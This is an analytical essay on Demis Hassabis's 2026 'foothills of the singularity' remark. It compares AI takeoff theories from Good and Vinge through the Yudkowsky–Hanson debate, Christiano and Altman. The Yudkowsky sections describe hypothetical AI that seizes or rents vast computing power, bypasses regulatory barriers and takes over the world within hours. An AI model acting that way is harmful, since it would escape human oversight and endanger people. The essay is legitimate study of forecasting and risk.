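# The "foothills of the singularity": is AGI arriving gradually, then suddenly?

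## What Hassabis said about the foothills of the singularity

In May 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, described the current stage of artificial intelligence as "the foothills of the singularity." The singularity usually means a hypothetical point at which AI starts to drive its own improvement faster than people can follow. The image suggests that AI has been climbing for some time and will soon reach much steeper ground.

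People who know the technology well disagree about how close we are to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive abilities. Andrew Ng, who cofounded the research group Google Brain, thinks it is decades away, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Demis Hassabis isn’t shying away from AI’s biggest questions*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July 2026 that "We are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk had been saying the same since January, as Axios reported in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Hassabis's view falls between theirs, but is much closer to Altman's and Musk's than to Ng's.

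Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought the company in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain in 2023. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. On 5 August 2026, less than three months after the speech, he stepped down as chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, as Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the laboratory. Hassabis still heads Isomorphic Labs, a spin-off that uses AI to search for drugs. He wrote of AGI, "I feel it is close at hand", in a statement on the change that 9to5Google printed in *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026).

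### The closing line

The phrase comes from the opening keynote of Google I/O, Google's yearly conference for software developers, on 19 May 2026. Most of the keynote was about products. *I/O 2026* (2026), the published version of the remarks by Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, discusses agents at length. Agents are AI models that carry out many steps on their own, using tools such as a web browser. Pichai presented a new model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which beat the older Gemini 3.1 Pro on almost all benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare models. He also expected Google's capital spending for the year to reach $180 billion to $190 billion, about six times the 2022 figure. Google's own AI chips, a key part of that spending, supply the computing power, or compute, that trains and runs AI models.

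Hassabis spoke last. He said that AGI was "now on the horizon" and that the moment was one of "immense promise, but also enormous responsibility", according to the blogger Reece (2026), who copied out the passage the next day. He ended by saying, "When we look back at this time, I think we will realize that we ..." Some in the audience gasped, according to *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis Predicts AI Singularity at Google I/O* (2026).

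Hassabis's sentence was more guarded than most retellings of it. He predicted how people will one day judge the present, and prefaced the prediction with "I think". A few days later he added that he had in mind a view from perhaps ten years ahead, which would be about 2036. Most retellings left out this future perspective. Semafor reported him as saying, in the present tense, "We're at the foothills of the singularity". Every's *Notes From the Foothills of the Singularity* (2026), an attendee's report, kept only the last four words of the sentence. An article headlined "Predicts AI Singularity" quoted the whole sentence at the very end. The Korean outlet Digital Today omitted the foothills and reported that Hassabis had placed the world at the "start of a singularity".

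The changes matter because being in the foothills means the singularity has not yet begun, and a claim about how 2026 will look from 2036 leaves ten years for it to arrive. But the headline writers had some excuse, since Hassabis himself was imprecise about where the singularity begins.

### The singularity as an era

Hassabis gave his fullest explanation in the same week as the keynote, in a conversation with Jonathan Levin, the president of Stanford University, although Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) didn't publish it until 18 June. When Levin asked what he had meant, Hassabis distinguished AGI, the technology, from the singularity, the period of history that AGI opens. He said this period would "effectively be a new human era".

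Hassabis's definition differs from the usual one. In August, Axios defined the singularity as the moment machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, and quoted his line alongside Altman's and Musk's under that definition. The usual meaning relies on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build a more powerful successor with very little human guidance, and the successor does the same. Hassabis takes that prospect seriously, but his definition does not depend on it. If people built AGI by ordinary research, and it then transformed medicine, work and science, his new era would have arrived without recursive self-improvement. A reader can therefore accept his statement and still doubt that AI will improve itself in a runaway loop.

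A few hours after the keynote, Hassabis told Semafor that the singularity, on his interpretation, "means the era that we're in". At Stanford he described it as the era "we will be in and around when the advent of AGI happens", which puts the present just outside it. The most natural reading of the two statements is that he pictures a period with no sharp beginning, whose early signs are already visible. That makes the singularity hard to date. He attaches a year only to the arrival of AGI, and that date depends on what counts as AGI.

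Hassabis told Big Technology early in 2026 that AGI means a system that can show "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all", including the creativity of the most admired scientists and artists. He was replying to Altman's remark that AGI is an under-defined term and that the field might agree it had already "whooshed by" the mark. Hassabis flatly rejected this and said nobody should turn AGI into a marketing term. At a summit in New Delhi that February, he said his definition had never changed and proposed an "Einstein test" of scientific discovery to go with it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. So Hassabis and another executive may be forecasting quite different machines even when they name similar years for AGI.

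### What he saw in 2026

Asked why he was saying this now, Hassabis pointed mainly to agents. "Agents are starting to work," he told Semafor, and "coding is starting to work properly", while parts of science and mathematics were speeding up. In an example Google had just shown on stage, its Antigravity 2.0 product, which directs groups of agents, built a computer operating system for less than $1,000. Semafor estimated that this would once have taken teams of engineers months. In an on-stage interview the day after the keynote, Hassabis said he had been making small video games with AI late at night, work that would previously have taken many months.

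Hassabis told Fast Company Middle East that DeepMind's early Atari programs were agents, and so was AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Those programs played games with clear rules and a score, while the agents of 2026 use ordinary software to do tasks people give them. At Stanford he called the newer agents "genuinely useful in people's workflows" but said these were early days. He also said there that he had been persuaded by several technologies coming together at once, some of them sooner than he had expected, rather than by any single advance.

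This is thin evidence. It consists of a demonstration by his own company, his experience as a user, and his sense that separate lines of work are converging. His sense of convergence deserves some weight because he has watched the field closely for decades. But he spoke of what people could "feel" this year, and he offered no measurement that would show whether progress is speeding up or steady.

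In an interview for Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, published on 26 May, Hassabis described the current state as "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents make engineers much more productive but people still direct the work. Axios added that systems were not yet improving on their own. Hassabis said that all the leading laboratories were "quite focused" on reaching that point because it would speed up research, despite the risks. Pichai's keynote included an example of soft self-improvement. In March, Google's internal AI tools for developers were processing half a trillion tokens a day (tokens are the small units of data that a model reads and writes). By 19 May, they were processing more than three trillion. Pichai said this use had created a "powerful feedback loop" that helped to improve Gemini 3.5. A sixfold rise in about two months is large, but it measures how much Google's staff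 used the tools and gives little indication of how much faster the models improved as a result.

The foothills image also implies that much of the climb remains. "I still think there's a lot more work," Hassabis said at Stanford. He told Semafor that an AGI will have to understand the physical world, which is why he sees video-generating models as a step towards AGI and not only as a consumer toy. He also suspected that an AGI would need to plan in images as well as in text. In the Big Technology interview, he said that nobody had yet worked out how to let a model keep changing itself as it learns from experience.

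### The date and the scale

In the week of the keynote, Hassabis told Fast Company Middle East that he expected AGI in 2030, "either plus or minus a year", and he said the same at Stanford. The automatic transcript from Stanford garbles the year into "20, 30", which could be misread as twenty or thirty years. He told Axios that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now saw 2029 as a possibility. By October he had shortened his forecast to two to three years, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

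Hassabis also said at Stanford that AGI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and would arrive ten times faster, over a decade instead of a century. He multiplied the two to get "a hundred X", and thought even that was an underestimate. Ten times as much change in a tenth of the time is a hundred times as much change per year, but the total change is still only ten times as large. The article headed "Predicts AI Singularity" reported that AI would be "100 times as impactful" as the Industrial Revolution, which reads as a claim about the total.

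Hassabis didn't specify a unit for "impact". He might have meant output, living standards, or the number of ways in which daily life changes, and each would give a different answer. The figure conveys how large he expects the change to be, but nobody could check it as stated. The decade fits the rest of what he said. If AGI came in 2030, someone in 2036 would be a little over halfway through the transformation and could look back on the foothills.

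### Why he chose those words

Hassabis chose the phrase deliberately. "We debated it back and forth," he told Semafor, explaining that he was closing the show and wanted to be "authentic about what I'm thinking with AGI". He told Axios that he also wanted governments, economists and the public to prepare with more urgency, which was "partly why I use some of the terms I used". He admitted that those terms were "a little bit provocative".

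Hassabis wanted people to prepare, and described the coming year of agents as "a little bit like a practice run" for AGI. He thought that Mythos, a model from rival lab Anthropic that was worryingly good at finding and exploiting software flaws, was a useful "warning shot" for businesses and governments. He told Fast Company Middle East that within a year or year and a half AI could worsen chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and he used his metaphor for the dangers too: "There's a lot that we're sort of in the foothills of now." He complained to Axios that economists he knew were not taking the matter seriously enough.

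A person can believe something and also choose the most arresting way to say it. Still, the admission makes the phrase weaker evidence about the pace of AI, because Hassabis picked "singularity" partly for its effect on listeners. He also had a commercial interest. At Stanford he criticised fellow AI leaders for sounding far too certain, and suggested that the public might be detecting ulterior motives in some of their messages, such as raising money. His own line closed a product launch by a company about to spend more than $180 billion in a year. This complaint applies less to his forecast of 2030, which he repeated in plain terms to several interviewers and gave a margin of error.

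The phrase "gradually, then suddenly" comes from Ernest Hemingway's novel *The Sun Also Rises* (1926), not from Hassabis. In the novel, a friend asks Mike Campbell how he went bankrupt, and he answers, "Two ways. Gradually and then suddenly." Applied to AI, the phrase is an interpretation of Hassabis's foothills metaphor that goes somewhat beyond his own explanations of it. At Stanford he urged society to "take this exponential seriously". A quantity that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double, so there is no point at which its growth changes from gradual to sudden, though the later doublings may seem abrupt to people who ignored the early ones. Hassabis gave a date for AGI and predicted enormous change in the decade around it, but he did not say whether progress towards it would change from gradual to sudden.

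## What the picture claims, and the pictures it competes with

Hassabis's image of foothills combines four claims:

1. AI advances in stages, with no single jump from weak systems to AGI.
2. The later stages come faster than the earlier ones.
3. The present is near the start of the steep part.
4. AGI arrives around 2030.

He has stated only the fourth outright. The third is the plainest meaning of "foothills", and he came close to stating it when he told Semafor that this year he felt "it's the beginning". The first two describe the shape of the ground in the metaphor. Any one of the four could be true even if the others are false, so evidence for one doesn't necessarily support the others.

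### What would count for and against each claim

A series of useful systems, each somewhat more capable than the last, would support the first claim. A single release that advanced capabilities by as much as many years of ordinary progress would count against it.

The second claim is testable only if it means that growth is superexponential, with a doubling time that gets shorter. Ordinary exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so it can't be a sign that the singularity is near. The claim would gain support if, on a measure chosen in advance, each increase by the same factor took less time than the one before. Constant or lengthening times would count against it.

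The third claim would be supported if those gaps shortened markedly within the next few years and there were signs that AI was taking over the work of improving AI from people. It would be wrong if progress stayed steady or slowed into the mid-2030s. The fourth claim is the easiest to check. Hassabis allowed a year either side of 2030, so a system that met his bar of "all the cognitive capabilities" by the end of 2031 would confirm it. He would be wrong if the best systems of early 2032 still lacked some ordinary human ability, such as learning continually from experience.

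The first two claims can hold while the last two fail. Suppose progress comes in stages that speed up. The next stage takes two years from the end of 2026, and each later stage takes 10% less time than the one before it. If AGI is two stages away, it arrives after 3.8 years, in the autumn of 2030. If it is ten stages away, it arrives after 13 years, around the end of 2039. Stages would not take less than a year until 2037, so progress would hardly look steep in the early 2030s. Evidence of acceleration therefore cannot date AGI unless someone also knows how many stages away it is. AGI could also come in 2030 without acceleration, through steady progress or one unexpected jump.

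### The intelligence explosion

The oldest rival picture is of an abrupt rise in machine intelligence, rather than the gradual one Hassabis describes. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good believed that humanity's survival depended on building the machine early, according to organism.earth's collection of his quotations. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build it in the twentieth century, but no one did.

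Good's argument shows that a better designer could make some further improvement, but not how large the improvement would be or how long it would take. If each advance makes the next one much harder to find, progress slows down, even though each machine is better than the one that designed it. Most later disputes about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, are about this gap in the argument.

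In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge attached the word "singularity" to Good's idea. He knew that John von Neumann had already spoken of an approaching singularity in history, but thought von Neumann had meant ordinary technological progress. For Vinge, the essential element was intelligence greater than human, whether it came from AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. Once such minds drove progress, he expected "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", perhaps "in the blink of an eye".

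Vinge also described foothills, listing symptoms that should grow as the singularity approached. Machines would take over higher and higher levels of work, and radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster. He still thought the event would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it. This is closer to "gradually, then suddenly" than anything Hassabis has said. If the singularity was not coming, Vinge wrote, improvement in computer hardware should level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it, leaving very powerful machines that never "woke up".

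Vinge also gave dates, because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In 2005 the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). Hassabis's date agrees with these earlier predictions, but the agreement adds little support, since Vinge drew his dates largely from the steady improvement of hardware and had no way of knowing which software methods would work.

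### Yudkowsky against Hanson

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about the explosion on a shared blog in late 2008. Häggström (2013) described Yudkowsky's scenario as a spiral of self-improvement that might take only weeks or even hours to produce an AI able to take over the world. Yudkowsky thought this reasonably likely if civilisation did not collapse first, while Hanson thought it quite unlikely.

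Yudkowsky's main argument was about feedback, which he illustrated in *Hard Takeoff* (2008) with two ways of holding a bond. An investor who keeps the same sum invested collects the same return each year, so the total return grows linearly, y = mt. An investor who reinvests the returns earns in proportion to the current total, dy/dt = my, so the total grows exponentially, y = e^(mt). An AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking resembles the second investor. Yudkowsky argued that once an AI can do this, either its improvements stop yielding further improvements and the process ends, or its abilities increase explosively, which he called going "FOOM". A gentle course between the two would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, a narrow gap he called the "soft takeoff keyhole".

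Yudkowsky also described other routes to a sudden change. An AI that was improving too slowly to matter might seize or rent thousands of times more computing power, much as adding uranium to a pile can start a chain reaction without any change in the physics. Or it might come to understand the theory of AI well enough to rewrite the standard textbook, which is around when he expected the real runaway to start. He contrasted the five million years in which our ancestors' brains grew about fivefold with the five minutes in which a program might spread to five thousand times as much hardware.

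Readers found weak points at once. One noted that Yudkowsky claimed to know that the keyhole was small while declining to make any quantitative prediction. He replied that estimating the size of a keyhole is easier than predicting the exact path of an asteroid that might pass through it. Another objected that his equation contains no keyhole, because m can take any value. This objection is hard to answer, since the quantity doubles about every seven years if m is 0.1 per year, and about every 25 days if m is 10. Feedback alone does not determine m, and Yudkowsky had no measurement of it.

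Hanson argued from economic history. In posts collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, he imagined a company, UberTool, that planned to use its tools to improve its tools in secret until it could suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Its tools never made it radically productive, even at improving those tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the difference lay in how quickly a project's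 output feeds back into the project, since Engelbart's tools helped his engineers but could not redesign the engineers' brains.

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed more about where change would happen than about whether it would be sudden. In 2011 they debated whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would dominate more of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Yudkowsky pictured a small team with "a brain in a box in a basement", while Hanson expected a much larger part of civilisation to take part. So far Hanson has been closer to right about the setting, since the leading models of 2026 come from several rival companies and depend on enormous computing infrastructure. An intelligence explosion could still begin inside one of those companies.

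Yudkowsky also told the 2011 audience that his thesis did not require technological progress to be accelerating beforehand, only that progress eventually produce an AI capable of improving itself. On his view, Hassabis's second claim is irrelevant, and steady progress could lead directly to a sudden takeoff.

The term "intelligence explosion" has since broadened. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use it for AI-driven research that compresses a century of technological progress into a few years. That would be enough time for elections, laws and several generations of AI models, unlike the weeks or hours in Yudkowsky's scenario.

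### Continuous but fast

By the late 2010s Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had become the leading advocate of gradual change. Alexander (2022) explained in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Hanson's version came to seem less relevant because machine learning had advanced much faster than brain uploading, which Hanson had expected to matter more. Christiano was only relatively gradualist, since he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

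In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) starts from the observation that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself. He therefore expected somebody to build a slightly worse AGI before anybody built AGI. He also expected that earlier system to transform the world, adding almost as much to growth and military power as AGI would.

Christiano turned this into a test based on world output, the total value of what the world economy produces. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. An economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. In a "slow" takeoff, the world economy grows at about six times that rate for several years before it first doubles within a single year.

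"Slow" here refers to the time between very powerful AI and overwhelmingly powerful AI, not to the wait before either arrives. Suppose overwhelmingly powerful AI is coming in 2035. In a fast takeoff, 2034 might look fairly ordinary. In a slow one, the economy would already have doubled in the preceding few years, and people would have felt drastic effects from about 2030. This is why Christiano could say that a slower takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous in comments later published with a conversation between the two (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He pointed out that the date of overwhelming AI is not fixed, and that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to be further from today. Both points are sound, since Christiano's comparison holds only for a given end date and does not establish what that date is.

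The word "slow" has caused so much confusion that some people want to abandon it. The LessWrong post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* proposed "smooth" and "sharp" instead, because readers predictably take "slow" to mean that AGI is far off. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander (2023) discussed a model by the researcher Tom Davidson and compared its takeoff to the face of Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the point a millimetre away, but "you still wouldn't want to ski down it." The model predicted about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. Of the competing pictures, Davidson's is closest to Hassabis's. It supports the first two claims and predicts that the steep part, once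 it starts, will be very steep.

Another forum post, *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, pointed out a flaw in Christiano's test. AI could improve smoothly for years while remaining a small part of the economy, and then seem to appear suddenly in the output figures. A reply worked out when this would happen if AI could substitute perfectly for human workers. Suppose AI's output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI's output goes from matching human output to three times human output, which raises the total from two to four times human output. Over the four years before that, AI's output grew from almost nothing to match human output. Together with ordinary growth, that more than doubled the economy, so the takeoff counts as slow.

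If AI's output grows tenfold a year, however, the economy's first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as people do. AI has added about 12% to the economy over the preceding four years, far short of a doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast even though AI's output grew at a constant rate. The dividing line between slow and fast is roughly a tripling of AI's output per year. Christiano's test therefore measures how quickly AI's contribution grows, and cannot by itself distinguish a smooth rise from a jump.

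Yudkowsky had a more basic objection to the test: he expected regulation and institutional delay to keep AI out of the output figures until an AI became powerful enough to bypass those barriers. In his main scenario, economic growth stays at around 5% a year until the world abruptly ends. He also denied that something "almost as good" must have "almost as much impact". Chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery, he argued, but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the planet. DeepMind's AlphaGo added few innovations to earlier programs, yet it broke the trend in computer Go.

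In response to the chimpanzee argument, Christiano argued that evolution did not select animals for usefulness, whereas engineers work directly on making AI useful, and progress tends to be smoother on whatever designers are aiming at. Yudkowsky replied that evolution still proves a small change in design can produce a huge range of abilities, even though it was not aiming for them. Such changes do exist, but the two mainly disagree about whether AI developers will reach one suddenly or through many useful intermediate products. The products of 2026 look more like what Christiano described, but on Yudkowsky's view the years before the jump could look like this too.

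### Altman's smooth curve, and the singularity in the present tense

In Sam Altman's version, progress is just as fast but feels less dramatic. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," wrote Altman (2025), in *The Gentle Singularity*. An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing can return, though a traveller falling into a large one might notice nothing while crossing it. Altman thought AI was similar, in that people come to treat each new wonder as routine. They are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, and soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. The curve of progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", he wrote, "but it's one smooth curve".

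This conflicts with Hassabis's image more than the two men's similar tone suggests. A pure exponential looks the same from every point on it. If the curve always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, people in 2015 could have said they were in the foothills with as much justification as people in 2026. The third claim requires a bend, where the growth rate starts to rise. Altman's essay also includes one. He described the use of AI in AI research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and noted that if AI let people do ten years of research in one year, or in a month, the rate of progress would be quite different. He expected robots that build robots, and data centres that build data centres, to have a similar effect. Altman thus describes a smooth curve and gives several reasons to expect its growth rate to rise, but he doesn't explain how the two fit together.

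Altman made some predictions that readers can check. He wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems able to work out novel insights, and it did. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) lists some of the results, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, which an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's Claude model released in November. Altman also suggested that 2027 might bring robots able to do tasks in the real world, but it is too early to check that.

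During 2026 several people said that the singularity had already arrived. Altman said so in July, adding that he was thinking about what came next for the first time in more than a decade. But in December he spoke of being "on the eve" of it. The two statements are hard to reconcile if he had a definite threshold in mind, so they are better evidence of his mood than of where AI stands. Elon Musk's reason, according to Axios, was that AI "is already superhuman at many things". But chess programs and pocket calculators have long been superhuman at some things, and Musk did not say how many would be enough for a singularity.

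Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers "the AI exponential", a narrower phrase that describes a growth rate and doesn't imply a threshold. Yet Anthropic expects something much like a threshold. Axios reported in August that the company said its Claude models were already helping to build more powerful AI and could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. At the time, people still chose the research goals and checked the results.

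Bauschard made the most careful case that the singularity has begun. He argued that AI now produces new knowledge and that some of this knowledge goes into building better AI, which is the loop that Good described. He based this on the overall pattern of results, and said his argument didn't need every one of them to hold. He was especially struck that Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis only three months after its partial result in August. That is good evidence of rapid progress in mathematics, but the evidence for the loop is weaker, because a mathematical discovery becomes part of the loop only if it helps someone build a better model. One of his examples was an OpenAI proof about multiplying matrices, the basic operation on which AI models run. It lowered the best known bound on the exponent from about 2.37 to 9/4. The exponent describes how the number of steps grows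 as matrices become extremely large, so a lower one need not make any actual chip faster.

### Whether anyone could prove the foothills wrong

Hassabis's foothills image is hard to refute because it is about how people will look back on the present, and in hindsight they can find foothills before almost any outcome. If progress is slow in 2030, a believer can say that the foothills are longer than expected. A sudden explosion would not refute the image either. Yudkowsky predicted in 2021 that after any fast takeoff, people would look over the history and "nod wisely" at the earlier systems that had foreshadowed it. He noted that the first nuclear reactor went critical abruptly, but that an hour earlier there had been a pile that was almost critical.

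The best reply is that Hassabis gave dates. He said at Stanford that people would recognise the foothills in ten years' time, which implies that the steep part should be obvious by 2036. His forecast for AGI can be checked sooner, at the end of 2031, or in late 2029 on the shorter estimate he gave in October. He has also set an unusually high bar for AGI and refused to lower it, so it would be awkward for him to claim success with a less capable system. He could still postpone the date, but the change would be visible.

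Progress before 2036 can also help distinguish Hassabis's picture from its rivals. If doubling times stay constant, AI will improve enormously, but a plain exponential will have described that progress better than a curve that bends upward. If they lengthen, progress will be slowing rather than approaching a singularity, as people who regard AI as a "normal technology" expect. An abrupt leap after years of steady progress would favour Yudkowsky's view. Only doubling times that shorten over several years would favour Hassabis's view over all of these.

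The claim that AGI will arrive gradually, then suddenly can be tested only if somebody chooses a measure of progress before seeing the result. Hassabis never chose one, and the choice affects whether progress looks gradual or sudden. AlphaGo looks like a small step if we count new techniques and like a leap if we plot the strength of Go programs.

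## Has AI advanced by steps, slopes or jumps?

Hassabis's first claim is that AI advances in stages, not in a single leap from weak systems to AGI. The history is hard to judge by eye because steadily accelerating growth can look flat for years and then suddenly steep, and strict scoring can make a small improvement look like a new ability.

### Three curves that begin alike

Exponential growth follows the same equation as Yudkowsky's reinvested bond, dx/dt = rx, where x is the quantity, t is time and r is a constant. While this pattern lasts, the quantity doubles every 0.69/r units of time.

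In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger. The simplest case is dx/dt = kx², where k is a constant, with the solution x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t). Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and x becomes infinite on a finite date, t = 1/(kx₀), when the denominator reaches zero. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Milder versions, dx/dt = kx^(1+a), also reach infinity on a finite date for any a above zero.

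S-shaped growth has a ceiling, K, and follows dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K). While x is tiny compared with K, the term in brackets is close to 1, so growth is almost exponential. Growth slows as x approaches K.

If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the doublings take 4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24, and so on. These times add up to 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into that period. This curve follows the milder hyperbolic equation with a at about 0.15. The table compares it with an exponential and an S-curve that start at 1 and also take 4 months to double the first time.

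| Months from the start | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% quicker | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 4.3 | 4 |
| 12 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| 24 | 64 | 415 | 60 |
| 36 | 512 | 3.8 million | 339 |
| 40 | 1,024 | infinite | 506 |

After a year, the three curves are still within a third of one another, and a little measurement noise would hide the difference. Two years later, one is approaching infinity and another a ceiling. So a short run of AI scores that fits an accelerating curve usually fits the other two about as well.

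A hyperbolic trend reaches infinity on a finite date, and nothing real becomes infinite, so the trend must break by that date at the latest. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found that the size of the British navy's largest battleships had grown roughly hyperbolically since the seventeenth century, on a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. In the decade before, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the Great Eastern, a civilian ship about five times as heavy as any before it. It lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

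An exponential curve has no bend, but people often see one, and where they see it depends on the scale of the chart. On a chart with an ordinary vertical axis, a quantity that doubles every four months stays in the bottom tenth until about 13 months before the right-hand edge. The curve therefore seems to turn upward in late 2025 if the chart ends in December 2026, but in late 2029 if it ends in December 2030. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the same growth is a straight line.

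### Why steady gains can look sudden

Long tasks can make gradual improvement look like a leap. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a mistake at any step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). At 99.9%, it succeeds about 90% of the time. The error rate per step fell tenfold each time, but someone who tracked only whether the task was completed would see the model go from almost always failing, to sometimes succeeding, to usually succeeding.

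This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and never corrected, but in practice agents can check their work. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of steps but catches and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes is effectively 99.9% reliable per step. Learning to check its work could take it from finishing a third of such tasks to finishing most of them, even if it still made as many mistakes at first.

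The same arithmetic was behind a dispute about "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In one of the paper's examples, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero at adding three-digit numbers until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then their scores rose sharply. If abilities really appear this way, nobody could predict them by testing smaller models.

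*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring produced most of these jumps. If a test gives credit only for a completely correct sum, a model's expected score is the product of its chances of getting each digit right. For a five-digit answer, a model that gets each digit right half the time scores 3%, and one that gets each digit right 90% of the time scores 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly with size. They found that more than 92% of the claimed jumps in one large collection of tests came from two all-or-nothing scoring rules. They also produced artificial jumps in image-processing networks by scoring them harshly.

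Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) later compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, the models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Harsh scoring therefore explains many of the jumps, but probably not all of them. Even where Schaeffer is right, a model's usefulness can change suddenly while its underlying skill changes gradually, because a person who needs a correct sum can't use one that is nearly right.

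Hassabis told his Stanford audience a similar story about DeepMind's first attempt to teach a program the video game Pong (transcript in McDowell, 2026). The program saw only the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen and was not told where the ball was. For months it lost every game 21–0 (Hassabis said it felt like six months but may have been two). Money was running out, and he wondered whether the company was ten or twenty years too early. Then the program won a point, which might have been luck. Soon it was winning many points, and then whole games.

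A score of zero doesn't distinguish a hopeless player from one who is about to win a point. The game also magnifies small differences in skill. When the first to 21 wins, a player who improves from winning 40% of the points to winning 60% goes from winning about one game in ten to about nine in ten. Both effects would make steady learning look sudden. But Hassabis was recalling events from about 2010 and gave no measure of how the program was improving before its first point, so one of the engineers' changes may have produced a real jump.

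### How often other technologies have jumped

The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies to see how common they are. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) measured each jump by how many years early the progress came. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in 5 years, a jump of 95 years. The group counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred years "large". It called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out from it.

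| | Jumps of 10 years or more | Large jumps | Robust jumps | Large and robust jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number found | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 large and robust jumps. They were the Pyramid of Djoser, the Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, a German gun that shelled Paris in the First World War, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missiles and a superconductor discovered in 1987. On average, jumps of this kind accounted for 14% of all the progress in a trend.

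These figures overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers chose trends they thought likely to contain them. AI Impacts found a large, robust jump in 12 of the 38 trends (32%), and treats that share as an upper limit for technology in general. Even so, Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had expected.

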